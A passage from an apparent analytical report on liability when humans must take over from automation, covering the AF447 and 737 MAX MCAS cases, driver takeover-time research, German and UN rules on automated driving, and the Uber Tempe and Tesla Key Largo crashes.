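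The court held that each fault had contributed indirectly but certainly to the deaths. It also rejected Airbus's argument that the pilots' errors had broken the chain of causation. Japan's Supreme Court had reasoned similarly in the Yaizu case.

The fault about the rating is the most convincing, because Airbus chose the rating without time pressure and with information that pilots did not have, and a higher rating would have affected every crew flying the type. The fault about stall recovery is the least convincing, because a recovery procedure helps a crew who know they have stalled, and BEA found that this crew never diagnosed the stall. The court pointed out that the angle of the wings to the air had reached 41.5 degrees, far above normal, but the A330's main displays did not show pilots that angle.

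Airbus could say that other crews had survived the same failure, so it was manageable and this crew had mismanaged it. The families could answer that each earlier incident was a warning, and that both companies had received several. The families' argument is better, because an assessment that relies on crews needs to rest on what crews do, and the incidents were the only real test of that. The strict standard for causation is harder for the families to overcome. A civil court can ask what would probably have happened, but the criminal court had to be certain how pilots who had died would have thought and acted in different circumstances.

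The presiding judge said of the pilots that "nothing can be held against them", and the court called the companies "solely and entirely responsible", according to AFP's *Air France, Airbus Convicted Of Manslaughter In 2009 Paris-Rio Crash* (2026). These statements go further than the convictions required, since the court did not rule out that the pilots had made errors. It could have convicted the companies while also saying that the pilots made serious mistakes in a situation nobody had prepared them for. The word "solely" had no effect on the penalty, because a criminal court does not divide responsibility into percentages the way the Miami jury did after the Cali crash.

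Each fine comes to a little under €1,000 for every person who died. Nelson Faria Marinho, who lost his son, told AP that he wanted executives to go to prison (*Brazilian grieving father says justice still missing*, 2026). The pilots' union welcomed the ruling.

Both companies said they would appeal the judgment to the Court of Cassation, which reviews questions of law and does not rehear the facts. Airbus objects in *AF447 Flight* (2026) that the ruling contradicts both the 2019 dismissal and the 2023 acquittal. If the ruling stands, a French manufacturer that rates a failure on the assumption that crews will cope can commit a crime by ignoring evidence that they don't.

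### One sensor on the 737 MAX

Boeing fitted the 737 MAX with larger engines than earlier 737s had, and these tended to push the nose up when the aircraft was already flying at a steep angle to the air. To counter this, it added software called MCAS, which tilts the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), by the US National Transportation Safety Board, describes how it worked:

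1. MCAS was active only when a pilot was flying by hand with the wing flaps fully retracted.
2. It started when either one of two sensors on the nose showed too steep an angle. Nothing required the second sensor to agree.
3. The pilot could stop or reverse it with the electric trim switches on the control wheel.
4. If the sensor still showed a steep angle five seconds after the pilot had let go of the switches, MCAS pushed the nose down again.

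A faulty sensor would therefore keep triggering the software for as long as the pilots kept correcting it. This happened on three flights:

| Flight | Gap between the sensors | What the crew did | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lion Air, the flight before the first crash | About 20° | Countered several nose-down inputs, switched off the electric trim, turned it on again, saw the problem return, switched it off for good and trimmed by hand | Landed |
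| Lion Air 610, 29 October 2018 | About 20° | Countered more than 20 inputs in six minutes, the last few only partly | All 189 on board died |
| Ethiopian Airlines 302, 10 March 2019 | About 59° | Countered one input partly and the next fully, then switched off the electric trim, but the nose still pulled down; the switches were apparently on again shortly before the end | All 157 on board died |

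After the first of these flights, the captain told an engineer about disagreeing airspeed and altitude readings. Indonesian investigators found that he had not reported that the stall warning had gone off throughout the flight, or that he had needed to switch off the trim. The next crew took over the aircraft with the same fault and without being told about the one remedy that had worked.

### What Boeing assumed

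Boeing rated an unwanted activation of MCAS as "major", the same rating Airbus had given the loss of airspeed. It based the rating on assumptions it used for all its models: that pilots would readily recognise the failure, could counter it without exceptional skill or strength, would take "immediate action" to relieve the forces on the controls, and would follow the procedures they had memorised. These assumptions agreed with the FAA's rules and guidance. The guidance gave no figure for "immediate", but a US House of Representatives committee reported in 2020 that Boeing had assumed a response within four seconds. The committee also found that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator and had judged the result catastrophic.

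The tests behind the rating were too easy because Boeing moved the stabiliser in the simulator as MCAS would have, but did not simulate the false sensor reading that triggered it. Its test pilots saw the trim wheel turn, felt the controls grow heavier and noticed the nose dropping. The accident crews had these cues too, but also a control column that shook to warn of a stall, and alerts that the two pilots' displays disagreed on airspeed and altitude. The Ethiopian crew also had a general caution light. The NTSB concluded that this combination did not prompt the accident crews to begin the right procedure at the first nose-down input, and that in all three flights the responses differed from what Boeing had assumed and the FAA had accepted.

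The procedure was poorly suited to the failure. It covered a "runaway" stabiliser, one that keeps moving when it should not, and Boeing expected pilots to recognise continuous nose-down movement. MCAS moved the stabiliser for about ten seconds, stopped, and moved it again after the pilot had trimmed, which a crew could reasonably take for some other fault.

In Boeing's defence, the first Lion Air crew found the right switches and the procedure worked for them, though it took them several activations to get there. But one crew's success proves very little when only a few mishandled cases in thousands are acceptable for this failure. The Ethiopian crew is a harder case for both sides. They knew about the switches because, after the Lion Air crash, the FAA had ordered airlines to remind pilots of the procedure. They used the switches while the nose was still out of trim, and then had to keep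 pulling on the column to stay level.

By issuing the reminder, the FAA chose to rely on pilots to handle MCAS failures for a few more months. In an analysis from late 2018, which the House committee later made public, the agency predicted around 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if nobody changed the software. Boeing's eventual redesign took most of the responsibility for handling these failures away from pilots. It compared the two sensors, shut MCAS off if they disagreed, and let it activate only once per steep-angle event.

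The NTSB's September 2019 findings are stronger as a criticism of certification than as an account of the accidents. They relied on preliminary accident reports, and the NTSB described its own work as ongoing, but the evidence of what Boeing's tests omitted came from Boeing's own documents and answers. AINonline's *Test Assumptions Faulty During 737 Max Design, Says NTSB* (2019) reported that NTSB chairman Robert Sumwalt described a gap between what Boeing and the FAA had expected of pilots and how the accident crews responded.

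### Boeing in the courts

US prosecutors never charged anyone with causing the deaths. In January 2021 the Department of Justice charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the United States, because two of its technical pilots had misled the FAA group that decides how much training pilots need, and the pilots' manuals left out MCAS as a result. The Department deferred prosecution, and Boeing agreed to pay about $2.5 billion, including a $243.6 million criminal penalty and $500 million for a fund for the victims' families. A jury acquitted one of the two pilots, Mark Forkner, in March 2022.

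In May 2024 the Department decided that Boeing had broken the agreement. Boeing then agreed to plead guilty, but Judge Reed O'Connor in Texas rejected the terms. In May 2025 the Department agreed to drop the charge in return for more than $1.1 billion in payments and spending on safety. O'Connor allowed this in November 2025, over the objections of some families.

Boeing settled most of the civil claims. In November 2021 it accepted liability to compensate the families of those who died in the Ethiopian crash, and the families gave up their claims to punitive damages. The first jury to set an amount awarded $28.45 million in November 2025 to the family of Shikha Garg, a United Nations consultant. Because Boeing had conceded liability, the jury did not have to decide how much the pilots were to blame or whether Boeing had been entitled to rely on them.

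The French court convicted Airbus partly for its rating and its silence towards airlines, while the American charge was about deceiving a regulator. American prosecutors therefore never had to prove what the pilots would have done with better information. For a company writing an automation policy, the American case is a narrower warning because it covers lying about a system that pilots must be able to override, but not an honest assessment based on careless assumptions.

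### Testing the assumption

The NTSB sent the FAA seven recommendations. It asked the FAA to require Boeing, and then the makers of most other passenger aircraft, to reassess failures for which they had assumed pilots would respond quickly, this time taking account of all the accompanying alerts. Where crews might not respond as assumed, the maker should change the alerts, procedures or training (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2019). The NTSB also asked the FAA to develop "robust tools and methods" for checking assumptions about pilots, and to write them into its rules.

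EASA has since put forward a structured method for validating what designers expect of crews, according to FlightGlobal's *EASA demands rigour in crew behaviour assumptions during aircraft certification*. In December 2023 the agency also finished revising its guidance on assessing equipment that flight crews use. EASA's *Comment-Response Document (CRD) 2022-07* (2023) records how manufacturers and national authorities shaped the text. EASA had proposed that manufacturers systematically film their tests with pilots, but dropped "systematically" after objections. Manufacturers that do not film must be able to show that their observers recorded everything relevant. Under the revised guidance, earlier tests may lead to changes in training and procedures as well as in design.

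The concession on filming is a loss for anyone who later has to judge an accident, because a video would show how long each test crew took and what distracted them, whereas an observer's notes depend on what the observer thought important. EASA also deleted its definition of "system function allocation", the division of tasks between people and equipment, because it decided the definition added nothing. The assessments still cover this division, but a common definition would have helped a lawyer compare two makers' documents.

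A fair test of the MAX assumption would have needed ordinary airline pilots with no warning of the fault, a false sensor reading with all its consequences, and enough crews to show how much slower the slowest were than the average. Researchers have since timed drivers taking over from automated cars in much the same way. Even such a test could not fully reproduce surprise, because pilots in a simulator expect something to fail.

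### Clauses on manual flying

The other response was to have pilots practise regularly, as Bainbridge had recommended, so that they could still do what designers assumed they could. EASA's *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025), which revises the 2013 bulletin on manual flying, tells operators to develop principles for manual flying and include them in their automation policy. The operating manual should state clearly when and how pilots may fly by hand, and pilots should know when they must use the automation, for example under high workload or in congested airspace. Operators should then adjust the policy based on recorded flight data.

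According to EASA, automation policies still vary widely in Europe. Some airlines require full automation except during take-off and landing, while others encourage pilots to disconnect it whenever possible below a certain altitude. EASA does not report how many airlines follow either policy. The revised recommendations are still not mandatory, and EASA decided that the problem did not justify a binding safety directive. An airline that requires full automation can therefore ignore the bulletin and continue to give its pilots very little in-flight practice at manual flying, although its lawyers might find it hard to explain after an accident why it had ignored the regulator's advice.

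The FAA issued its own guidance, an advisory circular on flight path management, in November 2022. It covers airlines' policies, procedures and training. EASA refers its operators to the circular but disagrees with its suggestion that pilots could do extensive manual flying in normal operations. EASA wants airlines to assess the conditions carefully first. This caution has some basis, because manual flying in busy airspace increases both pilots' workload and leaves them less attention for other tasks. The American approach is better for keeping pilots' skills from fading, because occasional practice in good weather may not be enough.

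Neither approach would have helped the crews in these accidents much. EASA's list of suitable conditions for manual flying excludes the band of high airspace where aircraft fly only 1,000 feet apart vertically, and Air France 447 was cruising in it. Pilots can practise manual handling at that height only in a simulator, so the training BEA found missing has to take place there. On the MAX, the pilots were already flying by hand, and MCAS operated only during manual flight. A policy of disconnecting the automation when confused would not have helped them unless it also identified the switches that disconnected MCAS, which they did not know about.

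ICAO has been slower. In a working paper for its 2019 Assembly, it was asked to examine the training systems and operating policies of a representative sample of countries, to find out how much pilots depend on automation and whether licensing rules prepare them to fly without it. The work went to ICAO's panel on training and licensing. In 2026 the panel was still reviewing automation dependency and possible remedies, according to Straume's 2026 paper for the controllers' federation, *Participation in ICAO Personnel Training and Licensing Panel (PTLP)*.

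## Taking back control of a car: experiments and the first laws, 2013–2021

Owners of automated cars usually get no training in taking over, unlike airline pilots, who rehearse failures in simulators. When the car requests a takeover, a driver who is reading, for example, has a few seconds to put down the book and drive. From 2013 onwards, researchers measured how long drivers need to take over. Germany in 2017 and UN regulators in 2020 then wrote rules for takeovers, and the experiments are the best evidence on whether drivers can follow them.

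Researchers usually define takeover time as the interval between the takeover request and the driver's first deliberate input, often a steering angle of 2 degrees or a brake pedal pressed by 10%. The time budget is the interval between the request and the moment the car would reach a situation it cannot handle, such as an obstacle in its lane. Because sensors have a limited range, the budget shrinks as speed rises.

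### Takeovers with and without time pressure

Gold, Damböck and colleagues (2013), in *"Take over!" How long does it take to get the driver back into the loop?*, put 32 BMW employees in a motion simulator. The car drove itself at 120 km/h in the right-hand lane of a motorway while they worked on a visual task, half of them on a handheld tablet. When the vehicle ahead swerved and revealed a crash in their lane, the car sounded a takeover request. Half the drivers had five seconds before reaching the crash, and half had seven. A second group drove the same road by hand, without a warning sound.

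| | 5 seconds | 7 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| First braking after the request | 2.06 s | 3.10 s |
| First steering after the request | 2.27 s | 3.65 s |
| Average peak acceleration, automated group | 6.81 m/s² | 5.67 m/s² |
| Average peak acceleration, manual group | 2.89 m/s² | 1.78 m/s² |

Drivers given less time to take back control reacted faster but drove worse. Three of those given five seconds stopped for no reason or swerved onto the hard shoulder. Only a minority in either automated group looked over their shoulder before changing lanes, and the danger of this did not show because the next lane in the simulator was kept empty. Even with seven seconds, drivers who had been out of the loop manoeuvred harder than manual drivers with five. The manual group was small, with 13 usable drivers, but the difference between the groups was large.

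Most requests in real traffic would be less urgent, for example before a planned motorway exit. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, tested such takeovers with 26 drivers, who either read a newspaper or monitored the system. Requests came at random intervals of 30 to 45 seconds in normal motorway conditions, according to The Engineer's *UK team flags importance of transition time for driverless cars*. The drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to take control, according to the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017). Those who were reading took longer, and their times varied more. Eriksson, Petermeijer and colleagues reported in *Rolling out the red (and green) carpet* that having no time pressure delayed drivers by a median of 2.1 to 3.5 seconds, depending on how engaged they were in another task.

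The longest takeover times probably reflect choice as much as ability, since a driver with no reason to hurry can finish reading first. They are therefore poor evidence of how fast people can respond, though carmakers still have to plan for them. Eriksson and Stanton warned against using experiments on emergencies to set lead times for ordinary takeovers, and against designing for the average driver.

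### The average of 129 studies

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants in total. The studies' 520 average takeover times had a mean of 2.72 seconds and a standard deviation of 1.45 seconds, and ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

The standard deviation measures variation between experiments and understates variation between drivers, because each of the 520 figures is an average over a group of drivers. Adding two standard deviations to the mean gives 5.6 seconds, but this does not show that about 95% of drivers respond within that time. Zhang and colleagues declined to recommend a safe time budget because crashes come from extreme cases, such as a driver who is asleep. The reported averages are also too short because they exclude participants who never reacted. Only five of the studies used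 a real car.

The comparisons within studies are more useful for anyone writing rules:

| Condition | Change in mean takeover time |
|---|---|
| Long time budget, compared with a short one | +1.35 s |
| Holding a device | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed beforehand, compared with alert and without a task | +1.19 s |
| Visual task without a device in the hand, compared with no task | +0.29 s |
| Some request, compared with none | −0.58 s |
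| Second takeover, compared with the first | −1.00 s |
| Request by sound or vibration, compared with a visual signal only | −1.41 s |

The figures for closed eyes and for sound or vibration each rest on five or fewer studies. Age made no clear difference. Whether the driver is holding something matters far more than whether she is looking at a screen, so Zhang and colleagues recommended banning handheld tasks wherever takeovers might be urgent. Practice also matters, so the overall average is too optimistic for a new owner. Most studies tested the same people under several conditions, whereas an owner's first urgent request to take over may come after months of uneventful driving.

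Researchers still do not agree on a sufficient time budget for a takeover. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles and found recommendations between 5 and 15 seconds. Seven seconds was a common choice for distracted drivers, although some of the studies found that it left drivers with a poor grasp of the situation. A minority of drivers took much longer than the rest to take over, and times in real cars could differ substantially from those in simulators. With very long budgets, drivers may mistake an early request for a false alarm.

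Liang and colleagues therefore propose that the car predict how long its driver will need and add a buffer. In the studies they compared, the recommended budgets left an average buffer of 6 seconds beyond a takeover time of 2.65 seconds. An adaptive budget makes engineering sense but complicates the legal duty, because two drivers in identical cars would get different amounts of time. A court would need to know what the car had predicted and why, so the car would also have to record that.

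### From holding the wheel to driving well

Takeover time ends when driving begins, but a driver may be holding the wheel without knowing what is behind her. Kuehn, Vogelpohl and Vollrath, in *Takeover Times in Highly Automated Driving (Level 3)*, a study by the German insurers' accident research body and a university in Braunschweig, timed the steps separately. They tested 60 people aged 20 to 76 in a fixed simulator, in four groups that drove by hand, monitored the automation, read articles on a tablet or played Tetris on one. In the automated groups the car travelled at 120 km/h and sent a request before each of five difficult situations. These are the times by which 90% of the drivers in the most distracted group had completed each step:

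1. They looked at the road after 3 to 4 seconds.
2. They had their hands on the wheel and feet on the pedals after 6 to 7 seconds.
3. They had switched off the automation after 7 to 8 seconds.
4. They had glanced at a mirror and at the speedometer after 12 to 15 seconds.

About 90% of the drivers who had only been monitoring had their hands on the wheel after 2.5 seconds. For four seconds or more, most of the Tetris players had the automation off but had not yet checked their speed or the traffic behind them. They still braked for the next critical event as promptly as the manual drivers did, kept similar distances and drove somewhat more slowly. A first glance in the mirror is also only an indirect sign of awareness. Kuehn and colleagues concluded that the takeover period must exceed eight seconds if 90% of drivers are to react correctly.

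Some drivers did not respond within 10 seconds, so the simulated car stopped itself. The drivers knew they were in an experiment about takeovers, and each drive lasted around five minutes.

The difficulty continues after the driver begins to steer. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving*, a 2024 study, reviews experiments in which some drivers braked but could do nothing else to prevent a collision. Some researchers found that drivers almost never regained stable control in certain situations, and recommended that in those cases the car stop by itself without asking the driver to take over.

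### Germany's 2017 rules

For years, it was legally doubtful whether drivers in Germany could read while their cars drove themselves. According to the research service of the Bundestag, the German parliament, automated driving from Level 3 upwards was impermissible, or at least problematic, until international and German law changed in 2016 and 2017. The new sections 1a and 1b of the Road Traffic Act took effect on 21 June 2017.

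Under section 1a, the person who activates an automated driving function and uses it to control the car is still its driver, even though she is not steering by hand. Britain's Vehicle Certification Agency's *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles* describes the same kind of car differently, as one that performs the driving task "instead of the driver". The German wording keeps a human in the legal role while the machine does the work. Section 1b, in the official text published by juris, which runs the federal legal database, then sets out what that person may and must do:

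- She may turn away from the traffic and from the controls, but she must stay *wahrnehmungsbereit*, ready to perceive, so that she can take over at any time.
- She must take over without delay when the system asks her to.
- She must also take over without delay when she recognises, or obvious circumstances mean that she ought to recognise, that the conditions for using the function as intended no longer hold.

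The permission covers only systems that meet the act's technical conditions. A later Bundestag paper explains that a driver who turns away while using only assistance systems may still be negligent. The manufacturer's description of the system also affects the driver's duty because it sets out the intended use. An owner who has never read it could break the law by leaving the function on where the manufacturer did not intend it to be used.

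In *Rechtssicher Fahren mit automatisierten Fahrzeugen* (2017), the consumer federation vzbv complained that the bill did not define a timely takeover request or intended use. According to a Bundestag document, the Bundesrat, which represents the federal states, objected that the bill shifted the remaining risks largely onto the driver, and asked for a fundamental revision. The act as passed requires the car to give notice with "sufficient" time in reserve but does not specify how long.

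The legislators had some excuse for not setting a minimum time for drivers to take back control, because the experiments supported no single number and a figure in a statute is hard to change. But they could have told a ministry to set one. Without it, a driver could not know how much time her car had to give her, and a maker could not be sure that it had given enough. In German civil law, "without delay" means without culpable delay, so a driver may take the few seconds that a careful person would need, but a court would have to decide how many.

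The vagueness matters less for people injured in a crash. The vehicle's registered keeper was already strictly liable to them, and compulsory insurance covers the claim. The 2017 act kept these rules and, for harm caused by automation, doubled the cap on strict liability for deaths and injuries to €10 million. The driver is also civilly liable unless she proves that she was not at fault. Where the keeper is strictly liable anyway, the driver's readiness to perceive mainly affects whether she faces a fine or prosecution for negligent injury or homicide.

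### UN Regulation 157

For more than three years the German rules had little to apply to, because they required a system to meet international rules or have a special approval. The first such international rules were Regulation 157 on automated lane keeping, which the UN's forum for vehicle regulations in Geneva adopted in June 2020. The regulation took effect on 22 January 2021, and the United Nations treaty record lists 57 parties. The original version covered motorways at up to 60 km/h, according to *UN R157* in the GlobalAutoRegs database. An amendment raised the maximum to 130 km/h and added rules on lane changes, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022). The amendment took effect on 4 January 2023, according to *UN Regulation No. 157* from UNECE, the UN commission that runs the forum.

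The regulation binds carmakers seeking approval, and its rules on takeovers mostly concern what the car must do:

1. The car must recognise every situation that requires the driver. For a planned event, such as the end of the motorway, it must send the request early enough to stop before that point if nobody responds. For an unplanned event, it must send the request as soon as it detects the problem.
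2. It must keep driving safely after the request. It may slow down, and it must make the warning more insistent within four seconds.
3. If the driver has not taken over, it may begin a stopping manoeuvre no earlier than ten seconds after the request, unless the car or the system has a severe failure.
4. It then brakes in its lane with the hazard lights on, aiming for a deceleration of no more than 4 m/s², until it stands still or the driver takes over. The amended version also provides for lane changes during this manoeuvre.

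The ten seconds are therefore the minimum time for which the car must keep handling the driving by itself. An unexpected obstacle may be less than ten seconds away, in which case the car must make the emergency manoeuvre itself. The driver's duty to respond comes from national law, so the ten seconds do not entitle her to wait until they are nearly over. If a German court found that a careful driver would have responded in four seconds, she could be at fault for taking longer, even though the car was still handling the driving.

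The regulation also defines readiness in technical terms. The driver must be in her seat with the belt fastened, and the car must detect at least two signs that she is available, such as blinking, a conscious head movement or an input to the controls. If it finds fewer than two in 30 seconds, it warns her, and if she does not react within another 15 it must send a takeover request. If a driver falls asleep, the car could thus have to drive without her help for about 55 seconds, or nearly two kilometres at 130 km/h, before it begins to stop.

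When the car asks the driver to take back control, any on-board display in use for something other than driving must switch off, as UNECE explains in the regulation's introduction. The rule does not cover handheld phones, although holding a device delays drivers most. Each country still decides what drivers may hold or read.

### A takeover at 130 km/h

A car at 130 km/h covers 36.1 metres every second. In the table, the car is assumed to hold this speed until the driver has taken over or, if nobody responds, until it begins to brake after exactly ten seconds. The 90% figures come from the most distracted group in the study by Kuehn and colleagues, which drove at 120 km/h.

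| Time after the request | Distance covered | What has happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2.72 s | 98 m | An average driver in the 129 studies has begun to steer or brake |
| 6–7 s | 217–253 m | 90% of distracted drivers have their hands on the wheel |
| 7–8 s | 253–289 m | 90% have switched off the automation |
| 10 s | 361 m | The car may begin to stop if nobody has responded |
| 12–15 s | 433–542 m | 90% of those who took over have checked mirror and speedometer |
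| 19 s | 524 m | A car whose driver never responded is standing still |

The average driver in the studies uses a little over a quarter of the ten-second window. Of the distracted drivers, 90% switched off the automation within eight seconds, but ten seconds was not enough for those drivers to also check their speed and the traffic behind. The regulation partly addresses this. If the driver takes hold of the wheel after a request, the car hands over control only once it has confirmed that she is looking towards the road or the mirrors. A camera cannot establish whether she has understood what she sees.

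If the driver does not respond, braking from 130 km/h at 4 m/s² takes nine seconds and 163 metres. The car then stands in a motorway lane with its hazard lights on, among vehicles travelling at up to 130 km/h or, on parts of the autobahn, faster. At the original limit of 60 km/h, the whole sequence from takeover request to standstill would take 14 seconds and about 200 metres, usually in congested traffic, where other drivers are more likely to expect a stationary car. Raising the limit made both the takeover and the automatic stop more dangerous, which helps explain why the amendment had to deal with lane changes during the stop.

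### What the car has to record

Both sets of rules require records that show who was driving. An ordinary crash recorder is poorly suited to this because it is designed to record an impact.

| | German Road Traffic Act, section 63a | UN Regulation 157 recorder | Ordinary crash recorder |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it records | Control passes between driver and system, the system requests a takeover, or the system has a fault | The system goes on or off, requests a takeover, or begins an emergency or stopping manoeuvre; a severe failure or a collision occurs | A crash, or a jolt like one |
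| What it stores | Time and position | The event, its reason where relevant, date, time and software version | Speed, braking, seat belts and airbags, typically from about five seconds before impact |
| How long it keeps the data | Six months, or three years if the car was in an accident | National law decides; when the memory is full, the oldest entries go first | Usually until a later event overwrites them; locked after a serious crash |

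If the car in the example hits a stationary lorry eight seconds after the takeover request, a crash recorder with five seconds of data would start three seconds too late to cover the request. It would show the car's speed and braking, but perhaps not whether the driver or the system was in charge. The Regulation 157 recorder would show that the system was on, when it issued the request and whether the driver had taken over, but not the car's speed. A court would need both records and would have to match their clocks.

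Regulation 157 requires a timestamp accurate only to within one second. This is enough to show whether a driver ignored a request to take back control for ten seconds, but not whether she responded in two seconds or three. At 130 km/h, a car travels 36 metres in that extra second. Manufacturers may record more precise times, but the regulation does not require them to.

German law allows the authorities that punish traffic offences to request the data, which can confirm or contradict a driver's claim that the car was speeding by itself. The keeper must also arrange access for anyone who credibly shows that they need the data for a claim over an accident involving the car. A German injury claim normally expires three years after the end of the year in which the victim learned of the harm and of who was liable. If a crash happened in March 2026, the claim could survive until December 2029,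 but the car's data would be due for deletion that March. An injured person who waited could therefore lose her best evidence while she could still sue, though a careful lawyer would copy the data long before then.

### Can anyone stay ready to perceive?

The duty has two parts, one much harder than the other. The easier part is responding to a loud request, which most people can do if they are awake, sitting upright and holding nothing. The experiments support this fairly well, although a few drivers needed more than ten seconds even under ideal conditions. Kuehn and colleagues had built an imaginary system that detected all its own limits and never gave a false alarm.

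Recognising an obvious problem without a takeover request is much harder. A driver who has been allowed to watch a film will notice a burst tyre or a blaring horn, but not faded lane markings. Without a request, the law requires her to act only when circumstances are obvious. This limit protects her only if courts ask what was obvious to someone looking at a screen, because judging her by what a driver watching the road would have seen would in effect withdraw her permission to look away.

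Real cars can also give almost no warning. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios*, a 2025 study, tested two cars on the road and found that they requested a takeover about half a second before they left their lane. A driver who was reading could not have responded in that time. Neither car would satisfy a rule that requires sufficient notice, so a fair court would first consider whether the maker was liable. Without a record of when the car made the request, the court would have to rely on the driver's account.

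The words "at any time" are also realistic only if people stay alert. Kuehn and colleagues reported early results from a second experiment in which drivers without another task could not stay alert through long automated drives, especially when they were short of sleep. Bainbridge described the same limit on monitoring in control rooms. The German rule is more realistic than an order to watch the road for two hours, because a driver who may read is less likely to doze off. But the tasks that keep her awake also make her slower to take back control, especially if she has to hold something.

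As written, then, a careful driver can meet the duty only when the car does its part. Regulation 157 lists most of what the car must do, including making a loud request, monitoring the driver with a camera and performing a stopping manoeuvre as a last resort. The driver's duty would be fairer if it were as specific, requiring her to stay awake, keep her belt on and her seat upright, hold no device, and respond to the first request. She can know whether she is doing each of these things, and a camera could check most of them, though with some loss of privacy. The Regulation 157 recorder stores a reason when the car requests a takeover because the driver seems unavailable. It does not have to store what she was doing before any other request, so she cannot use it to prove that she was ready.

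Some researchers are already studying drivers who do not have to stay ready. In *The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving during sleep*, a 2025 simulator study, participants reclined at 45 degrees, some with permission to sleep. When they had to take over, the system raised the seat and gave them 30 seconds, three times the minimum under Regulation 157, before the car came to a standstill. A sleeping driver would not meet the German legal requirement to remain ready to perceive, however reliably she woke up.

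## Who was held responsible for crashes with driving automation, 2016–2026

German law specified when a driver could look away from the road. The United States had no comparable federal statute, so after a crash, prosecutors and juries decided what a driver who relied on the car should have done and what the manufacturer should have expected of that driver.

The first widely reported death came in May 2016, when a Tesla Model S drove into the side of a lorry crossing a road near Williston, Florida, and killed its owner, Joshua Brown. The car was running on Autopilot, Tesla's Level 2 system, which steers and controls speed while the driver supervises. The NTSB blamed the lorry driver for failing to give way and Brown for relying too much on the automation, but it also found that Tesla's design had let him disengage from driving for long periods. In 2017 it recommended that six carmakers, including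 Tesla, restrict such systems to the conditions they were designed for and find better ways to detect whether drivers were paying attention. These recommendations became the core of the case against Tesla at a 2025 trial in Miami.

### The test car in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own automated driving system killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. She was crossing away from a crosswalk. Rafaela Vasquez, a safety operator, sat behind the wheel. Uber employed her to watch the road and take over if the system made a mistake. The NTSB's 2019 report on the crash reconstructs the last seconds from Uber's data and a camera inside the car:

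| Time before impact | The system | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 s | | Looks down |
| 5.6 s | Detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle | |
| 5.2–2.7 s | Switches between "other" and "vehicle" | |
| 2.6 s | Classifies her as a bicycle | |
| 1.5 s | Places her partly in the car's path and plans to steer around her | |
| 1.2 s | Finds that it can no longer steer around her, and holds back any braking for one second | |
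| About 1 s | | Looks up |
| 0.2 s | Sounds an alarm and begins to slow gently | |
| 0.02 s | | Takes the wheel |
| 0 s | Hits Herzberg at 39 mph | |

The software did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. Each time it reclassified Herzberg, it discarded her earlier movements, so it could not tell that she was walking into the car's path. Uber had added the one-second pause before braking to keep false alarms from making the car brake hard unnecessarily. If braking could no longer prevent a collision after the pause, the system would only slow gradually and warn the operator. Uber had also switched off Volvo's own emergency braking while Uber's system was driving. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the crash, and its braking avoided a collision in 17.

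The car still had enough time to stop when its software first classified Herzberg as a bicycle. She was about 50 metres away, and from 44 mph the car needed about 28 metres to stop at the hardest braking Uber allowed. Uber's design relied on Vasquez to step in during any delay between the system detecting something and acting on it, but it didn't alert her to the delay until a fifth of a second before the impact.

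Vasquez was not watching the road. She was streaming a television talent show on her personal phone and had looked away for about a third of the drive. Her lawyers later argued that she was only listening to the show and was reading work messages on another phone. Tempe's police concluded that an attentive operator could have avoided the crash.

The NTSB gave Vasquez's inattention as the probable cause. It also found that Uber had assessed risks poorly, supervised its operators badly and done too little about their complacency, and it traced all three to an inadequate safety culture. A few months earlier, Uber had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one, and managers rarely looked at recordings from the operator-facing cameras. Five days before the crash, Robbie Miller, a manager in the testing programme, warned executives by email about dangerous behaviour by the cars and their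 operators. Vasquez had driven the same route in automated mode about 70 times, conditions close to those under which Bainbridge thought monitoring fails.

Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks of the crash. In March 2019 Sheila Polk, the county attorney handling the case, announced that she had found no basis for charging Uber. She did not publish her reasons. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in August 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

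Prosecuting Vasquez was defensible because she was paid to keep off her phone, which anyone can do, unlike staying alert for hours. Polk's decision not to prosecute Uber is harder to defend, partly because she made it eight months before the NTSB published its findings about the company. Swiss judges convicted Skyguide's managers for a staffing practice, and French judges convicted Airbus and Air France for organisational faults that contributed only indirectly to deaths. The evidence that Uber had left one bored person to cover for known weaknesses in its software was similar, but no court weighed it.

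### The crash at Key Largo

George McGee commuted about 100 miles between Boca Raton and Key Largo in a 2019 Model S. On the evening of 25 April 2019, he was driving on Card Sound Road, a rural two-lane road, with Autopilot engaged. The two sides agreed on the following account, according to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025). Autopilot limited the car to 45 mph on that road. McGee pressed the accelerator and reached 62 mph, which overrode the speed control but left other parts of Autopilot on. Then he dropped his phone and reached down for it.

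The road ahead of McGee ended at a T-junction. The car detected a stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, but it neither sounded an alert nor braked. It hit the Tahoe, which struck Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside it. Benavides Leon died and Angulo was severely injured. McGee told the emergency operator that he had been looking down.

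He admitted that he would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet away. At 62 mph the car needed 11 seconds to cover that distance, several times as long as drivers in most takeover experiments took to respond. He also admitted knowing it was his job to react to stop signs, but he had expected the car to help him avoid collisions and to stop for a parked car.

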